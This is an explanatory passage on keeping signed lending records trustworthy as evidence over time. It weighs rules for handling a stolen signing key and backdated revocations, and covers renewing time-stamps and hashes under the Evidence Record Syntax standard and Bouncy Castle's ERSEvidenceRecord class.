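Under Abak's rule, every record signed with the stolen key drops to the Core grade, including the genuine one from March. The date inside the March record can't restore its grade, because the thief could have written that date. To rely on the record, the checker would need independent evidence of its date, such as a time-stamp from an outside authority.

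Abak's rule is safer against forgers, but a dishonest lender could exploit it. By announcing that its own key had leaked, the lender could weaken every record it had signed, including those that helped the applicant. Figuera's rule preserves the older evidence, but only if the lender can't choose the revocation date. A lender that could backdate the revocation to February could disown the March record. Somebody other than the signer should therefore set the date, after looking at the evidence of the theft.

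Weakened cryptography is a slower problem. Brandner and Hunter (2004), in the draft standard *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, point out that some signed documents must remain usable as evidence for 30 years or more, and that hash functions and keys can weaken in that time. The finished IETF standard, which has the same title, addresses this by adding a new time-stamp before the old method fails. The new stamp covers the original data and the earlier time-stamps, so it shows that they existed while the old method was still reliable. A stamp obtained after the failure can't show this, because a forger could have replaced the data by then.

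*Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, from the documentation for the widely used cryptography library Bouncy Castle, describes two kinds of renewal. If only the signature on the time-stamp is at risk, the lender can have a new time-stamp applied to the old one. If the hash function is weakening, the lender has to rehash the original data with a stronger function.

Some weaknesses in a hash function are more urgent than others. One kind lets somebody create two new files with the same hash. A lender could use it to prepare two versions of a future record, but not to replace one it had anchored years before. That would require finding a new file that matches the anchored hash, which is usually much harder. A regulator that learned of the first kind of weakness would probably still have time to order lenders to renew their old evidence.

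Renewing the evidence with a stronger hash function requires the original file. An outside body that holds only hashes can't renew the evidence alone, and nobody can if the lender has deleted the applicant's file after 25 months. If the hash function later fails completely, the checker should not accept a matching hash as proof that a copy the lender produces after the failure is genuine. A regulator that sets the minimum adversary that records must withstand should also decide who must renew the evidence and when, because a lender that expects to lose a dispute has good reason to let the proof expire.
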